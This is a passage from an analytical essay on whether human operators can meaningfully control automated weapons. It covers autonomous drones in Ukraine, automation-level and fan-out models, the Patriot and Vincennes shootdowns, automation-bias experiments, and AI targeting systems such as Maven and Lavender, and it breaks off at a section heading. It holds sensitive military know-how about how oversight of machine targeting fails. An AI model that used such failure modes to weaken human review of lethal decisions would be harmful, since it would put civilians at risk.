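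In early 2025, CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield in Ukraine, but Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian drones can find, select and strike targets without an operator. *Ukraine Drone Brief* also reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer and readable object-recognition software in a drone's wreckage. This shows that the drone could recognise objects, but it is weaker evidence about who or what chose the target on that flight. If no pilot chose it, the people who prepared the mission made the last human decisions about the strike.

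### Two weapons with a person in the loop

The phrase "in the loop" covers both the pilot who locks on to a carrier and the operator who approves a software proposal. The model of Parasuraman and colleagues shows how different their work is by dividing a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each function, from fully manual to fully automatic.

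The paper's scale for decisions has ten steps. At step 1 the computer offers no help. At step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at step 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at step 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. The border between "in the loop" and "on the loop" therefore lies between steps 5 and 6 of this scale, and the loop terms don't cover the paper's other three scales.

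The table applies the model roughly to the attack on the carrier. The ratings show how much of each function the machine performs.

| Job | Gathering information | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming a rocket by hand | None | None | None | Low |
| Flying a drone by hand | Low | None | None | Low |
| Flying a drone with automatic final approach | Low | Low | None | High |
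| Approving a machine's choice | High | High | Medium: suggests, then waits | High |
| Supervising with a veto | High | High | High: proceeds unless stopped | High |
| Setting a mission in advance | High | High | Full, within preset limits | Full |

Suppose the pilot of the drone with automatic final approach has followed the road for ten minutes, watched soldiers climb into the carrier and noticed a farm behind the next bend. An operator who only approves targets may see only a box, a label and a score of 0.93. If the software has not marked the bus behind the carrier and the screen shows only a close-up, the operator cannot take the bus into account.

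The approving operator may still make the better decision, because software can scan more video than a tired pilot, and CSIS reports that it can counter some decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. The model is useful because it prompts people to ask what the operator has seen and worked out before pressing the button, but it does not show which job is better or how much automation is too much.

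### How many machines can one person run?

Jamming is one reason to automate drones. Automation also lets one operator control more of them, which matters to a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy, according to a representative of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics quoted by 24 Канал. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed fan-out, a measure of how many machines one person can run.

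It depends on two times. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define *neglect time* as the time a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the person then needs to bring it back up. The formula is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

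Suppose a drone can search for 4 minutes by itself, and the operator then needs 30 seconds to check what it has found and send it to a new area. The operator can deal with eight other drones while the first one searches, so one operator can handle nine in total (4 / 0.5 + 1 = 9).

This result is an upper limit for identical drones that work independently. It assumes that the drones need attention one at a time and that the operator never rests. Nine drones at 30 seconds each fill the whole four-and-a-half-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Six drones would keep the operator busy for 67% of the cycle and seven for 78%, so the limit by that standard is six.

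The bigger difficulty is that drones over the same battlefield tend to need the operator's attention at the same time. If an enemy column appears and all nine drones flag a target at once, the last drone waits 4 minutes and the average wait is 2 minutes. If each drone gives the operator 30 seconds to veto its attack, the operator has only just finished checking the first target when all nine periods run out, and the other eight drones attack targets that no one has looked at.

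Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of only 30 seconds, the example gives 4 / (0.5 + 0.5) + 1 = 5. Waiting time includes both the time a drone spends in the queue and the time before the operator notices that it needs help. In an experiment to measure both, 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, supervised the four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits because the operator had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds. These unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

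The predicted number of drones per person fell by 36 to 67% when the waits were included, depending on how much the software helped. The smallest reduction, 36%, was in the version with automatic firing and a veto. The software's help backfired when it highlighted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule, because participants concentrated on improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the finding that unnoticed problems caused far more delay than queues is relevant to any job with a veto.

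Later research disagrees about whether fan-out estimates are too high or too low. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* used mathematics and simulation to consider varying interaction and neglect times, and software that chooses which robot the person should attend to next. It found that the largest manageable team is always at least as large as fan-out predicts. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common fan-out models and found that both overestimate how many robots a person can manage. It separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the person thinks it can, and the larger the gap, the fewer robots the person can manage. Better scheduling can shorten the queue of drones waiting for attention, but it won't by itself correct an operator's wrong idea of how long a drone can be left alone.

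A weapon's neglect time also depends heavily on what counts as acceptable performance. A drone may be able to circle for 4 minutes without crashing or getting lost, but a civilian car can drive up to the drone's target in 20 seconds. If the operator has to know who is near the target, the neglect time is closer to 20 seconds than to 4 minutes. With 30 seconds of interaction, the formula then gives less than 2, so each operator can handle only one drone.

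### The ironies of automation

A person who supervises several drones seldom flies any of them by hand. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits to explain why such a job can be harder than the one it replaces. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. The operator must then handle rare, difficult cases without the practice that easy ones used to provide.

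The operator's skill declines first. Bainbridge noted that experienced operators who have only been monitoring may have lost their proficiency. Yet people usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the task requires more skill than normal. If heavy rain prevents a drone's software from locking on to the carrier, the pilot has to fly the last 300 metres by hand, despite jamming and a delayed picture, and may not have done so for weeks.

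Operators also lose their sense of the situation. Bainbridge described plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has 30 seconds to veto an attack on the carrier, after watching another drone, has no such preparation and must decide from whatever is on the screen.

Bainbridge's third difficulty is that a computer may decide faster than a person and use more information, so the person checking it cannot follow each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If an army installed the software because it identifies vehicles better than people do, it is unclear why the person's opinion should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this checking an "impossible task", and later experiments and accidents have given reasons to take the warning seriously.

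The argument concerns machines that a person can take over, and nobody can take over a one-way drone after its link has failed. With such a drone, the operator has to apply their skill to the decision before lock-on. Bainbridge also recommended automatic shutdown where that is simple and cheap. A drone searching for a parked carrier could often break off and try again later, but a ship's gun facing a missile cannot wait.

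### Decisions that move to other people

The soldier with the rocket makes most of the decisions about the carrier alone, whereas many people share such decisions when the weapon is a long-range drone. In *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, Farrell (2026) describes watching a crew in southern Ukraine assemble the Zozulia, a heavy attack drone. Operators control it by satellite internet from a room that may be anywhere in the country, so the people who prepare the drone may not be the ones who see its target.

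*Planners* do more of the work as the range grows. CSIS spoke to an operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks oil refineries and other targets deep inside Russia. Before each mission he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages that describes the target, the air defences and each minute of the flight. He doesn't know the people who write the analysis. Routes for such drones usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. The final approach is still mainly manual, but other people have already chosen the target and the route.

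Commanders decide less about individual shots and more about the limits on a mission, including the risk to civilians they will accept. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) compares this with mission command, in which leaders state their intent, the risk they will accept and the outcome they want, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. The comparison is imperfect because a drone, unlike a human subordinate, cannot ask what the commander meant.

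*Data teams* influence targeting by choosing and labelling the footage used to train recognition software, work that had no equivalent in the soldier's job. According to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their software on new combat footage because Russian forces change their decoys and camouflage. If a technician labels a civilian lorry as a troop carrier, the mistake can affect every drone that receives the update, whereas a soldier who makes the same mistake fires a single rocket at the lorry.

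Developers decide what the operator sees and what happens if the operator does nothing. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a drone that has found enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that they will reach a residential area in 15 seconds. It sends the operator a request to approve a strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. Trabucco argues that people should examine the designers' choices and the planner's authorisation as well as the operator's conduct. Somebody must have decided long before the flight that the drone could fire without the operator's answer.

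The new jobs need different training, and current courses concentrate on the easiest part. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use drones with automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual flying took extensive practice. Ukrainian training programmes increasingly teach both modes. The shorter training is a large advantage for an army short of people, but a soldier can learn how to lock on to a carrier in an afternoon without learning which conditions cause the software to make mistakes or what the latest update changed. Cummings and Mitchell's participants first had 90 to 120 minutes of training and passed a test, but still left drones waiting because they had not noticed a problem.

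Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. The paper recommends that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible, and that they learn general strategies for unforeseen faults. For a drone pilot, this would mean regularly flying final approaches by hand and practising cases in which the pilot should refuse a target. Commanders would need to understand why the same recogniser produces mostly correct matches over an armoured column and mostly false ones over a town. Data teams would need to know what makes a vehicle a lawful target, because they label the vehicles.

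## Can operators catch the machine's mistakes?

Air-defence missile crews have supervised targeting software since the 1980s, long before drones carried image recognisers. Their software follows rules that engineers wrote, so its mistakes have different causes from those of a trained recogniser. But the crews do much the same job as a drone operator who approves attacks or can veto them.

### Two aircraft that Patriot shot down

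Patriot is a US Army system that combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. It fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, explains these modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base, killing both men aboard. The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them.

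According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), the coded radio query for friendly aircraft. Engineers had made the criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met those criteria.

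The battery crew checked for an IFF reply and got none. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that its aircrew didn't know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted channel that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

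The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, but only the longer one leaves much time to wait for a reclassification. The crew had also been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The US investigation concluded that they had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's summary, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

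An operator can catch a mistake only if something within reach contradicts the machine. This crew had very little that did.

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. Published accounts disagree about how it happened. According to the official summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same error. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered a launch.

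In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track on the screen. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that people could take a "second look" before any shot. An officer at the command centre now ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead. If Hawley is right, nobody knowingly decided to shoot at anything, although several people were supervising.

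US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. This figure does not measure the share of the software's errors that crews failed to catch, because it leaves out aircraft that the software mislabelled but the crews spared. Those cases are hard to count because they seldom lead to an inquiry.

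The Army asked Hawley's team to explain how its air-defence branch had got into this position. The team found that the software had misclassified aircraft and missiles in earlier tests, but developers had not fully fixed the problem and crews had not learned about it in training. The Army had also put inexperienced people in key posts and trained them through what its own inquiry called "rote drills". In his 2007 report, Hawley called the result automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, but he blamed much of it on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

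Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in 1992 and so had an interest in being proved right. But the Defense Science Board, an independent committee that advises the US secretary of defense, reached a similar view and recommended giving operators more awareness and control of each engagement. According to SpaceNews, the board still called Patriot's performance against missiles a "substantial success".

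### A crew that misread correct data

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system could track many aircraft at once and combine sensor data on large screens. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had worked as designed and provided accurate data.

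The crew had identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter soon after it took off. An operator had seen an IFF code that the crew associated with F-14s, but the airliner was not sending it. The equipment did not automatically follow the selected aircraft, so the code may have come from another aircraft at the airfield, which military aircraft also used. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the fighter label.

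The captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The aircraft was actually climbing, and had passed 13,000 feet by the time the ship fired. Three others supported the report, though the investigators could not establish whether they had reached that conclusion independently. The captain ordered the missiles launched 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

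He had less than five minutes, during a gun battle with Iranian boats in which the ship turned so sharply that books fell off the desks. The admiral who led the inquiry concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the findings, doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the decision. The aircraft was still approaching, had come from an airfield that fighters used and had not answered warnings. But he recommended that the main screen show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that the captain and his assistants did not have to look back and forth between displays.

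Human control can fail because operators trust faulty software, as the Patriot crews did, or because they misread correct information, as the *Vincennes* crew did. Teaching operators to distrust the screen might have saved the Tornado, but it would have been the wrong lesson for the *Vincennes* crew, who needed to read theirs more carefully.

*Machine Failing* (2024) traces both cases to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. Whether investigators blame the person or the machine often depends on how far back they look. The paper also cites the destroyer *John McCain*, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing 10 sailors. The US Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the navigation software.

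### The same problem in 2024

The difficulty remains despite better computers. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, after an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18s in the Red Sea that had been misidentified as anti-ship missiles. One crew ejected before the missile reached their aircraft. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second aircraft.

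The ship's IFF equipment and its data link with other units had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know IFF was not working. A missing reply therefore seemed to be evidence about the aircraft, when the cause was the ship's faulty equipment. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the crew also believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Even after someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

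Unlike the Patriot crew in Kuwait, the cruiser's crew had information that could have exposed the mistake. The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that he had lost track of the situation and his team could not help him recover. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also names too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" (colleagues speaking up) as causes. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group.

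### How the crews' role shrank

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examined whether such accidents belong to a longer trend. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated, and described which targeting tasks software performs in each and how upgrades changed this. They also recorded how fast each system responds and how many targets it can track or engage at once, as rough indicators of the pressure on crews. They studied human–machine interaction in four sets of failures: Flight 655, the Patriot shootdowns, and the destruction of a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian one over Iran in 2020.

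Bode and Watts found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision as software took over more tasks. Operators were left with a small but "impossibly complex" role, in which they had to understand a fast system's choices well enough to overrule the occasional bad one. No policymaker had stated that this was the right role for a person, but in their interpretation, decades of upgrades and routine use had made it seem normal. Hawley describes the same drift among Patriot crews, who became supervisors "by degrees" while their training and procedures changed little.

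The catalogue is good evidence of what the software can do but weaker evidence of what crews usually do, because a system with an automatic mode may spend most of its time in another mode. The four case studies all concern failures, so they cannot show how often supervision succeeds. Bode and Watts also support a new treaty on autonomous weapons, but a reader could accept their history and still oppose a treaty.

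### Automation bias in experiments

In an experiment, researchers can count both the mistakes people catch and the ones they miss. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flying task. Some had a computer that warned them of events and recommended actions. Students without the computer noticed 97% of one set of events on their instruments. Students with it noticed only 59% of the same events when the computer failed to mention them. Some also followed the computer's wrong recommendations, even though reliable instruments in front of them showed otherwise.

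In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task closer to air defence, identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then saw a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system, with varying descriptions of how well tested the adviser was. Horowitz and Kahn measured whether participants changed their answers.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and how the adviser was described also affected the answers.

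If soldiers follow the same curve, a half-day course on an AI-guided drone could take them from too little trust to too much. The experiment does not establish this, because it compared people who already differed in knowledge instead of teaching them. Its participants were also members of the public, who had no crew or commander and faced no incoming missile.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed another 9,000 people in a partly different set of nine countries and found that fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People evidently want a human to approve an attack, but the survey did not test whether the human would notice an error.

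### A list of 100 targets

Suppose software proposes 100 targets, 10 of which are errors, and a person checks each one. If the checker catches half of the errors, 5 remain, but if the checker catches only one, 9 remain, which is little better than having no check.

Checkers also reject some correct targets. In the table, where all the figures are invented, the careful checker rejects 9 of the 90 correct targets and the one who accepts nearly everything rejects 1. The table also includes a checker who decides by tossing a coin.

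| Checker | Errors left | Correct targets rejected | Targets approved | Share of approved targets that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Accepts nearly everything | 9 | 1 | 98 | 9.2% |
| Checks carefully | 5 | 9 | 86 | 5.8% |
| Tosses a coin | 5 | 45 | 50 | 10% |

The operator who decides by coin toss catches as many errors as the careful checker but contributes no judgement, because the approved list is as unreliable as the original. The number of targets an operator rejects is therefore poor evidence of good checking. The number of errors caught is also poor evidence unless one also counts the correct targets rejected.

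The careful checker prevents 4 more wrong attacks than the one who accepts nearly everything, but also misses 8 more correct targets. Being careful is worthwhile if a wrong attack is more than twice as bad as a missed target. For an army, hitting what may be a family car is plainly more than twice as bad as missing a parked lorry. For a ship, a missed target may be the missile that sinks it. In 1987 the US frigate *Stark* did not fire at an Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles then killed 37 of its crew. The Navy afterwards stressed to its captains, including the captain of the *Vincennes*, that they did not have to wait to be shot at.

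The share of mistakes a real operator catches also changes during a shift. The general who commissioned Hawley's study described the Patriot operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Better software may make this worse, because an operator who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has less reason to look hard at the next one.

### Do the remedies work?

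Training helps with one kind of mistake more than another. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues warned some participants specifically about automation bias. The warning reduced how often they followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed something the computer had failed to flag. A similar warning might therefore help a drone operator notice that a tractor has been wrongly labelled "tank", but not that the system has failed to label a bus.

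After 2003, the Army changed Patriot training to include incidents like the two shootdowns and taught crews how to question the system's labels. Yet in a 2006 test of upgraded software, Hawley's team found that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test crew's training had gone badly, so the result is weak evidence of what good training could achieve. In 2017 Hawley reported that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Courses had not become much longer, and operators still moved on before they were truly proficient.

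Displays of uncertainty have produced better results, at least in a simulator. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 pilots a decision aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw a continually updated measure of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

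Showing operators a confidence score helps only if the score is lower when the software is more likely to be wrong, and image recognisers' scores often aren't on unfamiliar scenes. A score also doesn't reveal faults in the checks around the software, such as IFF (identification friend or foe). On the *Gettysburg*, a message that IFF had failed might have been more useful than any score for the aircraft, because the crew would have known to ignore the missing reply. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

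*Forced delay* gives people time to think, if the attack can wait. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to wait for its suggestion, some had to decide for themselves before seeing it, and some saw it only on request. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

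A pause might well have saved the Tornado. The standby order that followed also forced a delay, but in Hawley's account it failed because an officer did not know or remember what ending it would do. After the second shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission. There were no more launches after that, mistaken or otherwise. There is often no time to ask permission to fire at a ballistic missile, but Hawley notes that by luck no more arrived.

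*A second reviewer* helps only if that person can disagree with the first. In the 100-target example, two independent checkers who each catch half of the errors leave 2.5 on average, compared with 5 for one checker. If either can veto a target and each wrongly rejects 10% of the correct ones, they lose about 17 correct targets instead of 9. A second checker who merely follows the first catches no additional errors.

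In Skitka and colleagues' experiment, pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the computer did not report and to follow its wrong directions. The two Patriot batteries and the four sailors on the *Vincennes* who agreed that the aircraft was descending suggest that this may happen because people who share a screen or hear each other's reports can repeat one mistake and take the repetition as confirmation. An army could reduce this risk by having the second reviewer identify the object from the raw video before seeing the software's label or the first reviewer's answer, though that takes longer and needs another trained person.

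### Would people do better without the software?

Unaided people make many mistakes too. A tired soldier looking through a sight can mistake a bus for a troop carrier, and the *Vincennes* crew reached a false conclusion that did not come from their computer. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that defending against a large salvo of ballistic missiles requires a high level of automation. In such an attack, operators who trusted the machine too little could let missiles through.

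So the software's errors that people miss have to be compared with the errors people make without it, and the number of attacks has to be counted too. Suppose officers working without software would draw up a list of 100 targets with 15 errors. The software with its least attentive checker, at 9 errors in 98 approved targets, would be more accurate. But if it also let the army attack ten times as many targets, there would be about 90 wrong attacks instead of 15, and probably more people wrongly attacked, despite the lower error rate.

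A fair test would give the same scenes, with known answers, to crews without the software, to the software alone and to crews using it. All three would have the same time limits, and the testers would count both wrong attacks and missed targets. The scenes would need a realistic proportion of targets, some failures the crews had not been briefed on, and long uneventful stretches. If crews with the software did better than crews without it, that would answer the objection that automation makes people careless, at least for those conditions. They would also have to do better than the software alone to show that their checking improved the targeting. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment with students doesn't settle whether the software reduces errors overall, because the 97% and 59% figures cover only events the computer missed. A computer that is right about nearly everything else could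 still reduce the total number of errors.

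## What does approval mean when software proposes the targets?

Patriot crews judged aircraft that were already coming towards them. An officer working through a software-generated target list may be judging a person or building that nobody would have considered without the software. The officer can reject any entry and the software cannot fire, so a person is in the loop for every attack. How much the officer's approval adds depends on what the officer looks at before giving it and what colleagues have already checked.

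### From surveillance data to a ranked list

The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which is unusually well documented. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works.

The software first combines data, which can include drone video, radar images, intercepted communications and documents. In 2024 the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and early leader of the project, said people used to spend 97% of their time collecting the data and 3% analysing it.

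Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box round each possible target, and analysts confirm or correct the labels. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Maven can also suggest targets, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). When a user selects one, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or missiles that could attack it, using measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result.

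The top entry on a target list is not necessarily the one with the highest estimated probability of being military. Suppose a program ranks sites by multiplying the probability that each is military by the value of destroying it, on a scale of 1 to 5. A suspected command post with a probability of 0.6 and a value of 5 scores 3.0. A lorry park with a probability of 0.95 and a value of 2 scores 1.9. The command post ranks first, despite an estimated 40% chance that it is not military. A reviewer who sees only the ranking could easily assume that the first site is the most likely to be military.

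In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement. The exercises only weakly support the claim about rigour and judgement, because the comparison concerns efficiency and doesn't count wrong targets. Many of the 2,000 presumably spent their time moving data between systems, but some were also in a position to notice a mistake.

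According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. It has reportedly improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the version in use in 2026.

### Where people can reject an entry

Israel's military, the IDF (2024), has published an account of the later steps, which it last updated in October 2026. It covers two tools, Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel") and Lavender, and describes four stages at which people can intervene:

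1. An analyst examines the basis of the software's suggestion, consults other sources if they are relevant, and decides whether the object or person meets the legal definition of a target.
2. An authorised intelligence officer approves or rejects the analyst's proposal.
3. An operational commander decides whether to strike, after hearing from other specialists.
4. Before the attack, staff take feasible precautions and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage of that particular strike. They may choose a different weapon or time.

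American planners follow a similar sequence for fixed targets, according to Albergotti's interviews with former military leaders. Central Command keeps a target list that the United States has compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to check satellite images for changes.

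People at different stages therefore approve different things. An analyst may approve the conclusion that a man belongs to an armed group, while a commander approves an attack on him in a certain house on a certain night. The analyst can be right about the man and the commander still wrong to approve the attack, for example if the man's children are asleep in the next room.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

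In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a report on Lavender by Yuval Abraham. Fortune (2024) notes that they also shared its accounts with the Guardian. Abraham had spoken to six Israeli intelligence officers who, according to Common Dreams, had first-hand involvement in using AI to generate targets in Gaza. According to the report, Lavender marks people as targets and the Gospel marks buildings. The Conversation writes that a third system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted the military when a marked person returned home, often to their family.

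According to the report's central passage, quoted by Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without requiring them to check thoroughly why a person was listed or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said the human role was often that of a "rubber stamp". Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, cites the Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets. These claims rest on different kinds of evidence.

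| Claim | Source | Israeli military's position |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 seconds' review per target, to make sure it was a man | One unnamed officer, on personal practice, in the passage Longreads quotes | Analysts must examine each target independently; no review time given |
| Lavender wrong in about 10% of cases | Abraham's report, as something the army knew | No error rate given; the tools reduce the risk of errors |
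| 37,000 potential targets | The Guardian, citing unnamed officials, according to Nover | Lavender is not a list of people cleared for attack |
| The Gospel generates targets "almost automatically" | An earlier +972 report, according to The Conversation | It suggests objects for an analyst to investigate |

Testimony from six people with direct experience is serious evidence, but outsiders cannot tell how typical their units were, and the 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of their own habit. The military speaks on the record, but it is responding to an accusation against itself and mostly describes what its rules require. Both accounts of the checks could be accurate if the rules required an independent examination and some officers skipped it.

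The two accounts of Lavender cannot both be accurate. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one, and called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The disagreement over the Gospel is narrower, since the IDF itself says the tool suggests objects with a greater potential for links to an armed group. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

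If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people, Lavender would have marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. This is not a casualty estimate, because neither figure measures how many of these people the army attacked. Checking that a target is male would remove few of the errors if most of the people wrongly marked were men. The report says that Lavender occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group, and any men among them would pass the check.

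RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. The military says it regularly updates the database and verifies its data. Without some such process, reviewers who caught one error would not prevent similar ones.

### What a reviewer can check in 20 seconds or 10 minutes

One person can review 180 targets an hour at 20 seconds each, or 6 an hour at 10 minutes each. Reviewing 37,000 entries once would take about 26 eight-hour shifts at the faster pace and about 771 at the slower one. At the slower pace, 100 officers could finish in eight days. A large army could therefore spend 10 minutes on each target if the targets will still be there next week, though perhaps a mortar crew that is about to fire and move could not.

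The table gives a rough idea of what the extra time allows, assuming that the files are already open on the reviewer's computer.

| What the reviewer wants to know | In 20 seconds | In 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the entry consistent? | Compare a name with a photograph | Read the file and look for contradictions |
| Is the evidence recent? | Read a date or a warning | Compare old and new satellite images |
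| Why did the software propose it? | Read a score or a one-line reason | Open one or two of the original messages or pictures |
| Who else is there? | Read someone else's estimate | Look through recent video, or telephone the analyst |

Neither period is long enough to watch a house for a day and learn who sleeps there. Somebody else has to have done that.

A 20-second final review can be reasonable if people have already examined the evidence carefully. Suppose an analyst spent two hours yesterday on the original intercepts and video, a second officer who had not seen the software's score agreed, and the file records their reasons. The final reviewer then only has to confirm that the building is the same and that nothing has changed overnight. Target entries could expire after a set time, so that an old one goes back to an analyst before anyone can approve it.

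The army would also need to know how often its list is wrong. It could pick 200 entries at random and have experienced analysts work through each one from the original evidence. If they found 20 errors, the error rate for the whole list would probably be between 6% and 14%. Without such an audit, the final reviewer has no basis for deciding how much checking an entry needs. If the analyst merely forwarded what the software suggested, the final review is the first real check, and 20 seconds is far too short for it.

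### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

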